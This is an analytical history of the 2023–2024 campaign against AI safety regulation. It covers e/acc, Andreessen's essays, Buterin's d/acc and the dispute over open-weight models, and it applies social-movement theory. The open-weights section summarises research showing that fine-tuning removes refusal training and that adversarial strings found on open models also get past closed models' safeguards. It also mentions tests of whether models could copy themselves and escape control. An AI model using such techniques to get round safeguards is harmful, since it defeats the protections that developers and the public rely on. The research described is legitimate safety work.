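# Accelerationists, open-weights advocates and venture investors against AI safety regulation, 2023–2026

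## Field theory, countermovements and the safety campaign of early 2023

Since 2023, legislators in the United States and Europe have debated whether to restrict the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for safety reasons. Several groups have organized against such restrictions. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022, wants AI developed as fast as possible and opposes regulating it. Other opponents are companies and researchers who defend the free publication of AI models. Venture investors, led by the Californian firm Andreessen Horowitz, also oppose restrictions, and they finance start-ups and, more recently, election campaigns. The groups share some members and some of their arguments.

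The campaign they opposed took public shape in about ten weeks of spring 2023, through two open letters and a Senate hearing.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a pause that covered all the important developers and that outsiders could verify. If the laboratories would not agree to one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories were to write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit.

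The rest of the letter attracted less notice, though it came closer to what legislators later debated. It asked for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, official tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, a system of auditing and certification, and liability for harm caused by AI. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory paused. The first signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had given away the image generator Stable Diffusion the year before, also signed.

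On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He proposed a new federal agency that would license the development of models above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also asked for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and for audits by independent experts. He said the scheme should exempt less capable models so that it would not stop start-ups, individual researchers or the open-source community. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified alongside him, disagreed about the agency. She wanted existing regulators to govern particular uses of AI according to their risk, rather than regulate the underlying technology.

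Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again. So did Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers, and the heads of three leading laboratories, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement proposed no policy, which probably helps explain why people who disagreed about the pause could all sign it.

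The overlap of names partly justifies calling all this a safety campaign, but a moratorium, a licence and a declaration of priorities are very different requests, and they would have affected different people. Several of those making them also had money at stake. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, a future competitor of OpenAI, in the same month as the letter that asked OpenAI to stop. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4, and an expensive licence keeps out rivals as well as dangerous models. IBM built its own models and sold them to businesses. None of this shows that anyone was insincere, but it means that a commercial motive alone cannot distinguish supporters of regulation from opponents.

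### Weights, openness and compute

Much of the later conflict depended on a few technical terms. A language model is essentially a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights (also called parameters) are the numbers by which it multiplies its input. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

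Anyone who has a model's weights, a fairly small amount of code and suitable hardware can run the model. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-4 on servers it controls and lets customers send in questions, so it can turn a customer away or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up that control over every copy. Other people can study the model closely, run it on private data without sending the data to anyone, and train it further for their own purposes, which may include removing its safeguards. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them online, and Meta could not get them back.

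An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its data and training code are public. "Open source" is a stricter term. In ordinary software, it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the human-readable code. Weights are not human-readable, and outsiders cannot work out how a developer produced them without the training code and some knowledge of the data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code and enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, all on terms that allow use for any purpose. Some models meet a demanding standard of openness, such as the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI published in 2023 with their training code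 and data, but many models called open source in this period came with little more than their weights.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It counts the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run (not the speed of the computers, with which people often confuse it). For models of the usual kind there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

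Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or text fragments, in the training run. The formula multiplies by six because each parameter requires roughly two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to work out how the weights should change. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23, operations. The 10^26 threshold that recurs in American rules is about three hundred times higher.

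A threshold based on training operations appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But operations are only a proxy for ability. Better methods extract more ability from the same computation, so a fixed threshold covers models of different ability in different years. Altman told the senators at the hearing that compute would be the easiest line to draw, but that the figure would have to change. He said he would prefer a threshold based on what a model can do, though that is hard to define.

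### Fields and their members

Wherever a legislature draws such a line, some companies will fall above it and others below, and each will have a view about where it should go. Identifying who was defending an established position in that argument, and who was attacking one, requires an account of what an established position is. The sociologists Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam offer one in *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (2011), which treats markets, social movements and government departments as strategic action fields. A strategic action field is a social arena whose members watch one another and share an understanding of what is at stake, who holds which position and what the rules are. Members can agree fully about how the field divides its rewards and still resent the division.

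American higher education is one of their examples. The country's 2,500 or so four-year colleges do not ordinarily form a single field, because each competes with the limited set of institutions it regards as its peers. But if Congress took up a bill to change the tax status of all of them, they would belong to one field for as long as the fight lasted, and would probably be on the same side. The boundaries of a field therefore depend on the issue. That is realistic, but it also gives the analyst much freedom in choosing them, and an organization that dominates a narrowly drawn field may be a minor presence in a wider one.

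Incumbents are the members of a field with disproportionate influence, and its rules tend to reflect their interests. Challengers have little influence over the rules but can picture a different arrangement. They usually do not rebel, because they depend on the existing order for their survival and a failed revolt could ruin them, so they take what they can get and wait. *The Theory of Fields and Its Application to Corporate Governance* (Fligstein, 2016) describes a case in which challengers stopped waiting. Until about 1980, the managers of large American companies dominated the market for corporate control, where people contest the ownership and command of corporations, and decided which firms would be targets for merger or acquisition. Their challengers were institutional investors, who raised money on the capital markets to throw out sitting management teams.

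Those challengers were well funded. Fligstein and McAdam observe that incumbents usually have more resources than anyone else in the field, but incumbents are defined by their control over its rules, which a rich newcomer may lack. Wealth is therefore some evidence of incumbency, but far from proof.

Many fields also contain governance units, such as the agencies that accredit American colleges, which oversee compliance with the field's rules from within. Fligstein and McAdam expect these units to protect incumbents when trouble arises, whatever the public reasons for founding them. They distinguish governance units from the state, which has authority over a field from outside. But state officials can also become allies of incumbents, because licences and other official recognition tend to confirm the position of whoever is already dominant.

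### How fields come apart and settle again

Fligstein and McAdam argue that members of a field constantly compete for small advantages, but that a real crisis usually starts outside the field. They distinguish three kinds of outside shock. Newcomers may invade, as the Teamsters union did in the 1970s when it set out to organize Californian farm workers and upset the relative stability that Cesar Chavez had achieved among them. Most commonly, change spreads from a neighbouring field. Rarely, a war or a depression destabilizes the state itself and everything that depends on it.

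A shock leads to conflict only if somebody interprets the change as a threat or an opportunity and has an organization that can act on that interpretation, and somebody then breaks the field's rules about acceptable behaviour. When others respond in kind, an episode of contention begins. This is a period of sustained mobilization on both sides, in which nobody is sure what the rules are or who has power. Such episodes can sustain themselves. Fligstein and McAdam cite Andrew Walder's study of the Red Guards in the Cultural Revolution, which attributes the fighting between factions to general chaos and uncertainty rather than to differing interests. In Walder's account, every group felt obliged to keep reacting to the others. One therefore cannot infer from the sides people end up on that they had opposing interests to begin with.

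The episode ends in a settlement, a new or restored agreement on the field's rules and positions. In Fligstein's corporate case, the investors won, and their victory brought with it the view that managers are the agents of shareholders and that their job is to raise the share price. This view passed into corporate law. Fields can be more or less settled, and some go without a settlement for decades.

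Most crises change less than that one did. Fligstein and McAdam describe the usual outcomes:

- Incumbents restore order themselves, through their own strength and the field's governance units, or by buying off some challengers with concessions.
- Powerful outsiders, above all the state, restore the old order but attach conditions. They may remove a discredited incumbent or promote a favoured challenger.
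- The field is transformed. Power changes hands, and ideas that used to belong to the opposition become the dominant ones. This is probably the rarest result, and it becomes more likely when the shock is unusually severe, when some incumbents or their allies defect, or when nearly all the challengers unite.

A field can also break up, either into several smaller ones or into no order at all.

Fligstein and McAdam call a field emergent when its members already have to take account of one another but have not yet agreed on the basic terms. Their example is the American car industry between 1890 and 1920. In an emergent field, it is not yet settled who will be an incumbent and who a challenger. Anyone who claims that incumbents in a new technology are defending their position therefore has to show that they already had one.

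The theory predicts that in a crisis, incumbents will at first appeal to the status quo and keep using the methods that brought them success, then turn to the state for help if they cannot defend their position themselves. New ways of describing the field should come from challengers or invaders. These signs distinguish the groups less well than they appear to, because challengers also take their grievances to the state. Challengers also depend on the existing order for their survival, so a small firm may oppose a new rule as fiercely as a giant does because the rule would put it out of business. Identifying an incumbent therefore requires knowing who had influence over the rules before the fight started, not just who opposes change. The 2011 article is a theoretical sketch that offers illustrations of its propositions, one of them an invented university, but no systematic tests.

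### When a countermovement forms

Research on countermovements differs from field theory in that it deals with why organized opposition to a movement appears when it does, rather than with positions. A countermovement is a movement that organizes against the claims of an earlier one. The standard account, David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg's *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), gives three conditions that favour its rise: the earlier movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some population, and political allies are available to help the opposition mobilize.

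The first condition matters because a movement that is getting nowhere gives its opponents little reason to organize, so opposition tends to arrive when the movement is beginning to win. Staggenborg (2024) describes this pattern in the case she has studied longest, in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*. Opponents of abortion were already mobilizing when several states reformed their laws and the first freestanding clinic opened in New York in 1970, and they could draw on the infrastructure of the Catholic Church. *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that legalized abortion nationally in 1973, was a great victory for the abortion rights movement, but its opponents gained momentum from it.

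Opponents of abortion failed to win a constitutional amendment in Congress, then turned to state legislatures and the courts. Their attacks kept the abortion rights movement alive when it might have faded after its victory. In 1992 the Supreme Court upheld *Roe* but allowed important restrictions, and both sides quickly declared defeat because, as Staggenborg notes, a sense of threat helps mobilize supporters. Neither side's own account of who is winning therefore deserves much trust. When the Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, abortion opponents began to quarrel about what to do next, so a countermovement may owe its unity largely to what it opposes.

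State action, rather than another movement, sometimes seems to trigger a countermovement. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, a study of organizations that opposed climate policy between 1990 and 2018, argues that government action provokes more opposition than scattered activism does, because laws impose costs on particular people and give opponents a definite target. In *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (edited by Derichs and Fennert, 2014), Ingrid El Masry describes how Tunisian women received equal rights from the state at independence, whereas women elsewhere had won them through long campaigns from below. An Islamist movement later contested those rights. To understand a dispute about regulation, one should therefore look at what governments were visibly preparing to do, as well as at who was signing letters.

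*Foundations of climate change denial* treats countermovements as very often the work of elites defending their interests against a movement that threatens to succeed. Its example is the campaign against climate policy that formed after the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, with help from think tanks funded by fossil fuel companies. That countermovement was also a defence by incumbents. But Meyer and Staggenborg's condition about threatened interests requires only that some population has interests at stake, not that the population is powerful. Small producers, hobbyists and religious congregations can all form countermovements. So even if opposition to AI safety rules meets all three of Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions, it may or may not have been a defence by incumbents.

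Two questions remain about the years from 2023 to 2026. The first is how far the campaign against safety regulation changed the rules that governments adopted, leaving aside rules that would have failed or been softened without it. The second is whether the campaign was a defence by incumbents in Fligstein and McAdam's sense, meaning that the people who ran it already had disproportionate influence over the rules of a settled field and fought to keep those rules.

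## The ideas of effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, 2022–2023

In May 2022, ten months before the pause letter, four pseudonymous Twitter users published a newsletter announcing effective accelerationism. One of them posted as Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, and another as bayeslord. The movement's name mocks effective altruism (EA), whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them consider advanced AI a grave danger.

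*Tech Strikes Back* (2024), Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic history in The New Atlantis, traces the group to late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio feature, early in the Covid pandemic. Many participants were engineers who felt stifled at large technology companies. In a March 2023 recording, transcribed on diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalls that they began by "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it. The group was therefore hostile to the safety movement from the start, when that movement had won almost nothing. Meyer and Staggenborg's account, in which opposition forms once a movement shows signs of success, fits the founders poorly.

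It fits the investors better. Asparouhova lists Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, among the technology figures who took an interest. Some of these figures added "e/acc" to their online names. Andreessen knew of the group before the pause letter, since the title of the March recording includes his Twitter name, "pmarca". But he wrote his first long essay on AI in June 2023, after the letter and the Senate hearing. Shin reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023) that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

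In December 2023 Forbes revealed, against his will, that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon had founded an AI start-up, Extropic, so he had a financial interest in rapid AI development, which readers could hardly take into account while they did not know who he was. He continued to argue for e/acc under both names, including in a 2024 episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*.

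E/acc has no membership, and nobody has counted its adherents. Asparouhova describes it as close-knit and online, and cites an informal Twitter poll in which supporters split about evenly between left and right. A contributor to *What is up with e/acc*, on the forum LessWrong, describes most supporters as apolitical people who like new technology, but gives no figures. The movement was probably small, and it mattered mainly because of who adopted its label.

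### The older accelerationism

The British philosopher Nick Land had been writing about acceleration since the 1990s. He sees capitalism and technology as a circuit that strengthens itself. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he calls this process nihilistic because it grows only in order to grow, and he describes mankind as its "temporary host, not its master". He does not promise that anyone will benefit. According to a reading of his work in the art journal e-flux, humans may eventually be discarded as a drag on the machine intelligence they are building.

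The founders of e/acc took from him the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but they think its growth is good and that people should work to hasten it. This turns a bleak theory of history into a cause. Xenogothic, who writes on the older accelerationist tradition, dismisses e/acc in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) as rebranded neoliberal optimism about markets. The Turing Church post *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* traces e/acc instead to the extropian mailing lists, where libertarian technologists used to discuss mind uploading and space settlement. That seems more accurate, since e/acc shares the extropians' politics and much of their programme.

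### The argument from thermodynamics

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of brief points that they published in July 2022. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy. The universe therefore favours futures in which this happens more.
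2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are successively more powerful forms of the same process.
3. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.
4. Free competition does so better than central control, and can be trusted with new technologies, including AI.

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who proposed that a process he calls dissipative adaptation helps to explain the origin of life. Behind it lies a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks derived in the late 1990s:

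P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

P(forward) is the probability that a system follows a particular path, P(reverse) is the probability that it follows the same path backwards, ΔS is the entropy produced along the way and k is a constant. Breaking an egg produces a great deal of entropy, so eggs do not reassemble themselves. But the formula compares a path only with its own reversal, so it cannot show whether an egg is more likely to break than to stay in its box. Jezos and bayeslord need to compare different futures in this way. England did derive a formula for such comparisons, but in it the probability of an outcome depends on how easily the system can reach it and on the energy of the final state, as well as on dissipation, so a future with more dissipation is not necessarily more probable.

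Entropy is also a poor measure of what the founders care about. A dark rock in the desert turns sunlight into heat about as thoroughly as a city covered in solar panels. Civilization can release energy that would otherwise stay in coal or uranium, but forest fires also release stored energy, and people don't value them for it.

Jezos and bayeslord extend their argument from life to capitalism using a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, in which natural selection raises a population's average fitness in proportion to the variance in fitness. If half the members of a population leave 1.0 offspring each and half leave 1.2, the average rises from 1.1 to about 1.109 in the next generation, but if all of them leave 1.1, it does not rise. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that regulation slows progress because it suppresses variety. But fitness in Fisher's theorem means reproductive success. The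 equivalent for a company is presumably profit or growth, and a profitable company may still be harmful.

The third step, from how matter behaves to how people should behave, has attracted the most criticism. In a comment under the *Notes*, a reader describes a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her decaying body will return nutrients to the ecosystem, as the universe wills. A fact about what tends to happen doesn't imply anything about what people should do unless one adds a premise about what is good. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a critic on an EA forum reports that supporters answer this objection by saying it is pointless to fight the universe, because you will lose. This is a bad reply for a movement to give, because acceleration needs supporters only if people can slow it down, and in that case they need a reason not to.

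The best defence of effective accelerationism does not rely on its arguments from physics. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, another LessWrong discussion, points out that Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness would be worse, which is an ordinary moral belief. The contributor to *What is up with e/acc* explains that many supporters see banning AI as like banning penicillin, because they expect AI to save far more lives than a rogue system is likely to take.

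A rough calculation can illustrate that argument. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. An AI that killed everyone would kill 8 billion people. Counting only people alive now, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than 6 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. Someone could therefore accept nearly everything the accelerationists hope for from AI and still favour a delay if they thought it would reduce the risk by more than that, though nobody could measure the reduction in 2023.

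The bar falls much further if one counts future generations, as longtermists do. Émile Torres explains in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (Truthdig) that many longtermists are cautious about AI because they think it could determine whether the universe fills with conscious beings or stays lifeless. The founders of e/acc also want intelligence to spread through the universe, and differ from longtermists mainly over whether humanity would get a second attempt.

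### Markets as the safeguard

The founders want to guard against dangerous AI by having many systems compete, so that customers reject the ones that behave badly and no single owner controls everything. They base this on a broader argument in the *Notes* that nobody at the top of a hierarchy can control a society well, because information degrades on its way up, the people in charge may be corrupt, and the system is too chaotic to predict. Markets, they argue, can adapt without anyone understanding the whole.

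This argument is partly right, since a company whose chatbot deletes its customers' files will lose customers. But customers mostly punish harms they suffer themselves, and the victims of a pathogen designed with a chatbot's help may never have bought anything from the chatbot's developer. Competition also corrects mistakes only after they happen, which is acceptable if the damage is limited. The safety movement's main claim is that the damage from AI might not be limited.

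It is also unclear whom the safeguard protects. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and Jezos describes himself as a post-humanist who expects intelligence to move into non-biological forms. A market that selected for the most capable intelligence could work as they describe and still fail to protect people. They add that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but they give no evidence for this, and viruses have done well without consciousness. The commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls it a smear to suggest that Jezos would accept an AI that killed everyone. That is probably right about what Jezos wants, but the objection is about what the market would select.

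In practice the founders were less radical than this. Asparouhova notes that both repeatedly said they supported alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering". On alignment, they disagreed with the safety movement largely over whether governments should compel developers to be careful.

### Andreessen's answers to five risks

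Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience and dropped most of the physics. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published in June 2023, he argues that AI will augment human intelligence and so improve almost everything people care about. He then responds to five fears about AI.

The first is that AI will kill everyone. Andreessen calls this a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it is not alive. But the worry does not depend on AI being alive. A chess program has no desires, yet it reliably takes an opponent's pieces, and a more general program could pursue a badly chosen objective just as reliably. His argument is stronger when he asks what would falsify the fear and how anyone would know that danger was near. The tests for self-copying that Altman had proposed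 to the Senate a month earlier were a partial answer. Andreessen also says that people who hold this fear demand measures up to and including air strikes on data centres. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that states should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, but the signatories of the spring letters had not asked for anything like that.

Andreessen next addresses the fear that AI will damage society through hate speech and misinformation, drawing on his experience with social media. He accepts that every platform must restrict some content, but thinks that any system of restriction inevitably expands under pressure from officials and activists. His evidence is a decade of content moderation, and many people who support safety rules would share his concern. However, he wrongly presents "AI alignment" as a name for such censorship. Researchers use the term mainly for the technical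 problem of getting a system to pursue the intended goals, which is closer to the previous fear, which he dismissed.

He answers the worry about unemployment with the standard economic argument that there is no fixed amount of work to be done. Higher productivity lowers prices, people spend what they save on other things, and new jobs appear. If AI replaced all existing labour, he expects the same cycle to repeat on an enormous scale. History mostly supports this argument, but in the past machines could not also do the new jobs. If AI could do them, there would still be plenty of work, but employers would have less reason to hire people for it.

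According to a guest essay in the Daily Maverick, he answers concerns about inequality by arguing that it comes from monopolies and regulators resisting new technology, and that cheap access to AI will reduce it. The essayist finds this a little less convincing than the argument about jobs. Cheap access helps users, but the profits may still go to the few companies that own the models and data centres.

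The last fear is that AI will help bad people do bad things, and Andreessen agrees that it will. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) reproduces his argument that a ban would be useless because AI is "math and code" and nothing like plutonium. He would instead rely on existing criminal law and on giving defenders AI too. The contrast with plutonium is right for a model whose weights are already public, but much less clearly right for the largest new models, which take thousands of scarce chips to train.

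### Baptists and bootleggers

In the same essay, Andreessen bases his theory of why people ask for regulation on the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 observation that bans on selling alcohol had two kinds of supporter. In Andreessen's version, "Baptists" sincerely believe that new rules will prevent a disaster, and "bootleggers" expect to profit from them (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He argues that the bootleggers usually win and that the result is a cartel that the state protects. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were too big to fail. He notes that those banks are now much larger.

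The theory has some force, because OpenAI was then proposing a licence that would have burdened its competitors. But the banking example is weak, since several of the largest banks also grew by taking over failing rivals in 2008, before the Act existed. Andreessen also applies the term "bootlegger" too broadly, writing that anyone who receives a salary or a grant for research on AI risk is probably one. By this standard almost every professional critic has a corrupt motive, and even sincere supporters of regulation who work on the subject full time could not count as evidence against his theory. The same standard would disqualify Andreessen, whose firm had led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI in March 2023.

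He concedes that identifying people's motives does not settle whether they are right. It is a separate question whether the large developers were trying to capture their regulators, and the answer depends on what they asked for and what they got.

### The manifesto

Andreessen published a broader statement, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, on 16 October 2023. Fortune (2023) counted 5,200 words in 15 parts, with "We believe" repeated 113 times. Andreessen (2023) argues that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he says, technology has to provide the growth. He also argues that markets direct technology better than planners can, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but insists that the machine serves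 people, which is close to the opposite of Land's view.

He supports the claim that innovation is inherently philanthropic by citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. The estimate is good evidence that most of the gains from productivity go to other people. But it measures how gains are shared and does not subtract harm to third parties, which is the subject of the argument over AI safety.

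Energy is nearly as central for Andreessen as it is for Verdon, who wants civilization to climb the Kardashev scale, a ranking of civilizations by the energy they use. Andreessen wants everyone to use as much energy as people in rich countries do now, and then a thousand times that much. The average American uses about 9 kilowatts. Eight billion people using a thousand times as much would use over 70,000 terawatts, more than half of the roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Nearly all of that would end up as heat and warm the planet by tens of degrees, even if the energy came from fusion. The target therefore makes sense only for a civilization that has moved most of its energy use into space. Andreessen hopes for settlements on other planets, but he also writes that there is no inherent conflict between the machine and the natural environment.

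In a brief passage on AI, Andreessen writes that slowing it down will lead to deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is a form of murder. This is the penicillin argument again, but without the comparison of probabilities. Deaths caused by moving too fast also count, so one has to estimate those as well as the deaths caused by delay.

404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes Andreessen's list of enemies, which includes existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, the precautionary principle, trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management. The list extends the dispute well beyond AI safety to ordinary practices that hospitals and airlines depend on. Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. But in June he had called the people worried about AI risk a cult, and an accusation of murder is normally directed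 at people.

### Buterin's dissent

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to the manifesto in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does serious harm. He also shares e/acc's distrust of concentrated power. But he considers AI an exception, because it could eventually replace humans as the most intelligent species and because survivors would have nowhere to hide from a hostile superintelligence.

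Buterin named his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralized, democratic and differential. He proposes to accelerate selectively, favouring technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. His examples include better vaccines and air filtration against pandemics, secure software, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. Each would make the world safer without requiring anyone to trust a central authority. In a January 2025 sequel he also discussed, as a last resort, an international means of cutting the world's available computing power for a year or two.

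Supporters of d/acc reject both central control and unrestricted acceleration. Their main difficulty is that many technologies help both attackers and defenders. For example, a program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first. Open-weight models are an especially difficult case, because publishing the weights spreads power widely but also gives attackers the same tool as everyone else.

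### "Doomer" and "decel"

E/acc supporters and their allies called their opponents "doomers" and "decels". "Doomer" already meant someone who expects a catastrophe. "Decel" is short for "decelerationist" and probably also echoes "incel", as does "safetycel", another label recorded by Studio Dirt, a newsletter about online culture. Calling opponents doomers, rather than saying that they overestimate the risk of a catastrophe, attributes their belief to pessimism, and evidence about AI can't confirm or refute that. Andreessen also grouped separate concerns under the word by applying it to people worried about extinction, hate speech or unemployment.

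The founders of e/acc cared about character as well as ideas. Jezos said he wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were the heroes, and Asparouhova describes the typical decel as a timid employee of a large technology company who chases promotions. Among their critics, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the founders "absolutely bonkers", and the critic on the EA forum called Jezos's philosophy weak and cowardly. In March 2023 the musician Grimes warned the founders that they were frightening people into agitating for regulation.

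The closest academic study of this language is *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), which compares one text from each of three camps: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction; Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms to marginalized groups. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what role science plays, and how much choice people have. They found that the manifesto presents builders as the agents of progress, optimism as a moral duty, and critics as Luddites or communists. They concluded that all three texts treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy the text proposes.

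The first finding supports the view that Andreessen turned a disagreement about risk into a moral one, although Oldenburg and Papyshev do not examine the words "doomer" and "decel" themselves. The second finding is less well supported, because MIRI warns that disaster will follow unless governments act, which implies that governments have a choice. Three texts are also a small sample for describing three movements, and Oldenburg and Papyshev present their work as a snapshot. The texts they chose are manifestos or similar documents, whose writers rarely dwell on their doubts. Oldenburg and Papyshev leave open whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route.

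## The defence of open weights in Washington and Brussels, 2023–2024

Most of the safety proposals of spring 2023 assumed that a company would stay in control of its model. Revoking a licence, the sanction Altman had proposed, helps only if the developer can then switch the model off. A developer that has published the weights cannot switch the model off, see what people ask it, or make anyone install a safer version. Some rules would fail even if developers cooperated. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), governments cannot enforce a watermarking requirement on open language models, because every available watermark can be removed.

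A strict version of the safety programme would therefore have stopped companies from publishing their most capable models. Altman's proposed exemption covered only less capable models, and nobody knew how long open models would remain exempt. Many people objected to this restriction even though they did not oppose safety testing and had no interest in accelerationist ideas about the will of the universe. They gave the campaign against regulation its most credible arguments.

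### The case against releasing some models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the fullest case for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that other people adapt to many tasks.) Several of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization in Oxford. They accepted that open release had until then done much more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. But they argued that some models in the near future would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

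Seger and colleagues begin with how easily users can remove safeguards. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter against unsafe pictures, which anyone could disable by deleting one line of code. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Further training, called fine-tuning, can undo this and costs far less than training a model from scratch. Seger and colleagues estimate that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest version of Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA. Someone who wants to misuse the model doesn't have to pay for that training, and running the model costs at most a few cents per question.

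Publishing one model's weights can also help people get around the safeguards on others. Researchers used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that made those models comply when added to a forbidden request. The same strings worked on GPT-4 and on closed models from Google and Anthropic.

Advocates of openness often reply by citing software, where they say publishing code usually helps defenders more than attackers because many people look for flaws and fix them. Seger and colleagues answer with an analysis by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in which the balance depends on five things: whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how easily the fixes spread. Most of these favour publishing ordinary software. Attackers would probably have found the flaw themselves,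 a patch usually removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. But nobody fully understands why a large model behaves as it does, so fixes tend to be partial. Many also make the model refuse more requests, which gives criminals no reason to install them.

This is a good reply to the comparison with software, though Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative. It works best for flaws in the model itself. If a model helps someone find a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can still patch it, and may have used the same model to find the flaw first.

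As alternatives to full release, they suggest letting independently chosen auditors download the weights, opening access in stages, and paying outsiders who report dangerous behaviour. They also want governments to enforce standards through liability, licences or fines when the stakes are high enough. The weakness of these alternatives is that somebody has to decide who gets access, and a developer with that power may delay or deny access to its harshest critics.

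### The case for openness

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defends open weights with more qualifications than its political allies usually made. Its 25 authors came mostly from universities, but some worked for Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models) and Mozilla.

One concern among open-weights advocates is who decides what a model may say. The developer of a closed model decides alone and can change the rules overnight. Anyone can adapt an open model to different standards, which matters more as people come to rely on chatbots for information. The argument is strong, but this freedom helps fraudsters evade a careful company's safeguards as well as helping dissidents evade corporate censorship.

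Openness should also help competition, because a start-up can build a product on a free model and run it wherever computing is cheapest. This helps companies that use models more than those that want to make them. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that training the Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices, so most small companies depend on a few rich ones continuing to give models away. Openness also does little to reduce concentration in the AI chip market.

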